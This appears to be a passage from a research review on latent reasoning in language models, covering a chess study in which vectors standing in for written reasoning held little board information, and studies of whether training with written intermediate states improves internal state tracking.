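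### Silent thoughts in chess

Sometimes the vectors contain almost no information about the problem. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to suggest a chess move. The model first learned to write a five-part explanation. Further training replaced the first two parts with four vectors, and reinforcement learning then rewarded legal, strong moves.

Kshirsagar changed the four vectors in several ways and counted legal moves on 100 positions, before and after the reinforcement learning.

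| The four vectors | Legal before | Legal after |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of a matching length | 48% | 60% |
| Removed | 44% | 57% |
| Replaced with zeros | 1% | 9% |

The model did as well with random vectors as with its own, so it evidently didn't need information about the board from its own vectors. Its performance collapsed with zeros, probably because that input was unlike anything in training. The model's own vectors were also nearly identical across boards, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. A readout tool that recovered the upcoming piece about 94% of the time from the model's written reasoning found nothing coherent in the vectors.

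Reinforcement learning had still improved the model, and Kshirsagar argues that the improvement is in the weights, not in the content of the silent thoughts. In a larger test of the final model, with 1,000 positions, removing the vectors reduced performance by a small but significant amount, while replacing their content did not reduce it.

The study covers one base model and one training run for each stage. Three of the five parts of the explanation stayed in words, so the model could do its board-specific work there. The model chose the chess engine's preferred move only about 10% of the time, roughly the rate expected from random legal moves. The result is a reason not to assume that vectors called "thoughts" contain reasoning, but it is not evidence about tracking updates, because the prompt gave the current position and the model never had to track a series of moves.

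Other latent models behave differently. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a model for mathematics problems. On problems Switch had solved with its latent steps, substituting random vectors of matching length lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and skipping the steps lowered it by 19 points. Differences in task, training and choice of test problems could all contribute to the disagreement.

### Does training with written states help without them?

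Training a model to write out its states could strengthen its internal tracking by teaching it the update rule. It could also weaken that tracking, because a model that can always read the last state from the text has less need to keep it in its hidden states.

The closest evidence comes from Liang and Pan's tests, which removed parts of CODI's training. When they stopped training the two modes to have similar hidden states, the last intermediate state still appeared in the vectors. It disappeared when they also removed the training on written states. Both modes use the same weights, so learning to write the states seems to have changed how the network represents them when it does not write.

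CODI also scored higher than the answer-only models at every modulus in the table. But it had six extra vectors to compute with, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning to write. Intermediate states can also appear without written training. A three-layer model trained only on answers showed them for five updates, though a five-layer one showed hardly any.

Other results don't settle whether learning to write a chain helps or hurts tracking without one. The models in *Ceiling of a Task* failed without their written chain, but this doesn't show that the same networks would have tracked better if they had never learned to write one. Tsilivis and colleagues' models did better, but they were trained with fewer and fewer written states, which may have mattered more than first learning to write them.

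None of these studies separates the effect of writing from the effect of practice without writing. A direct test would train two identical models on the same number of answer-only examples. One would also train on examples with written states, and the other on equally long examples that teach the same updates one at a time, without chains. Both would then answer without any written states or extra vectors. Reversible updates would be the most informative, since neither model could succeed by ignoring the early part of the sequence. CODI's advantage was also smallest on these updates, at 8.7% against 5.4% for modulus 41.
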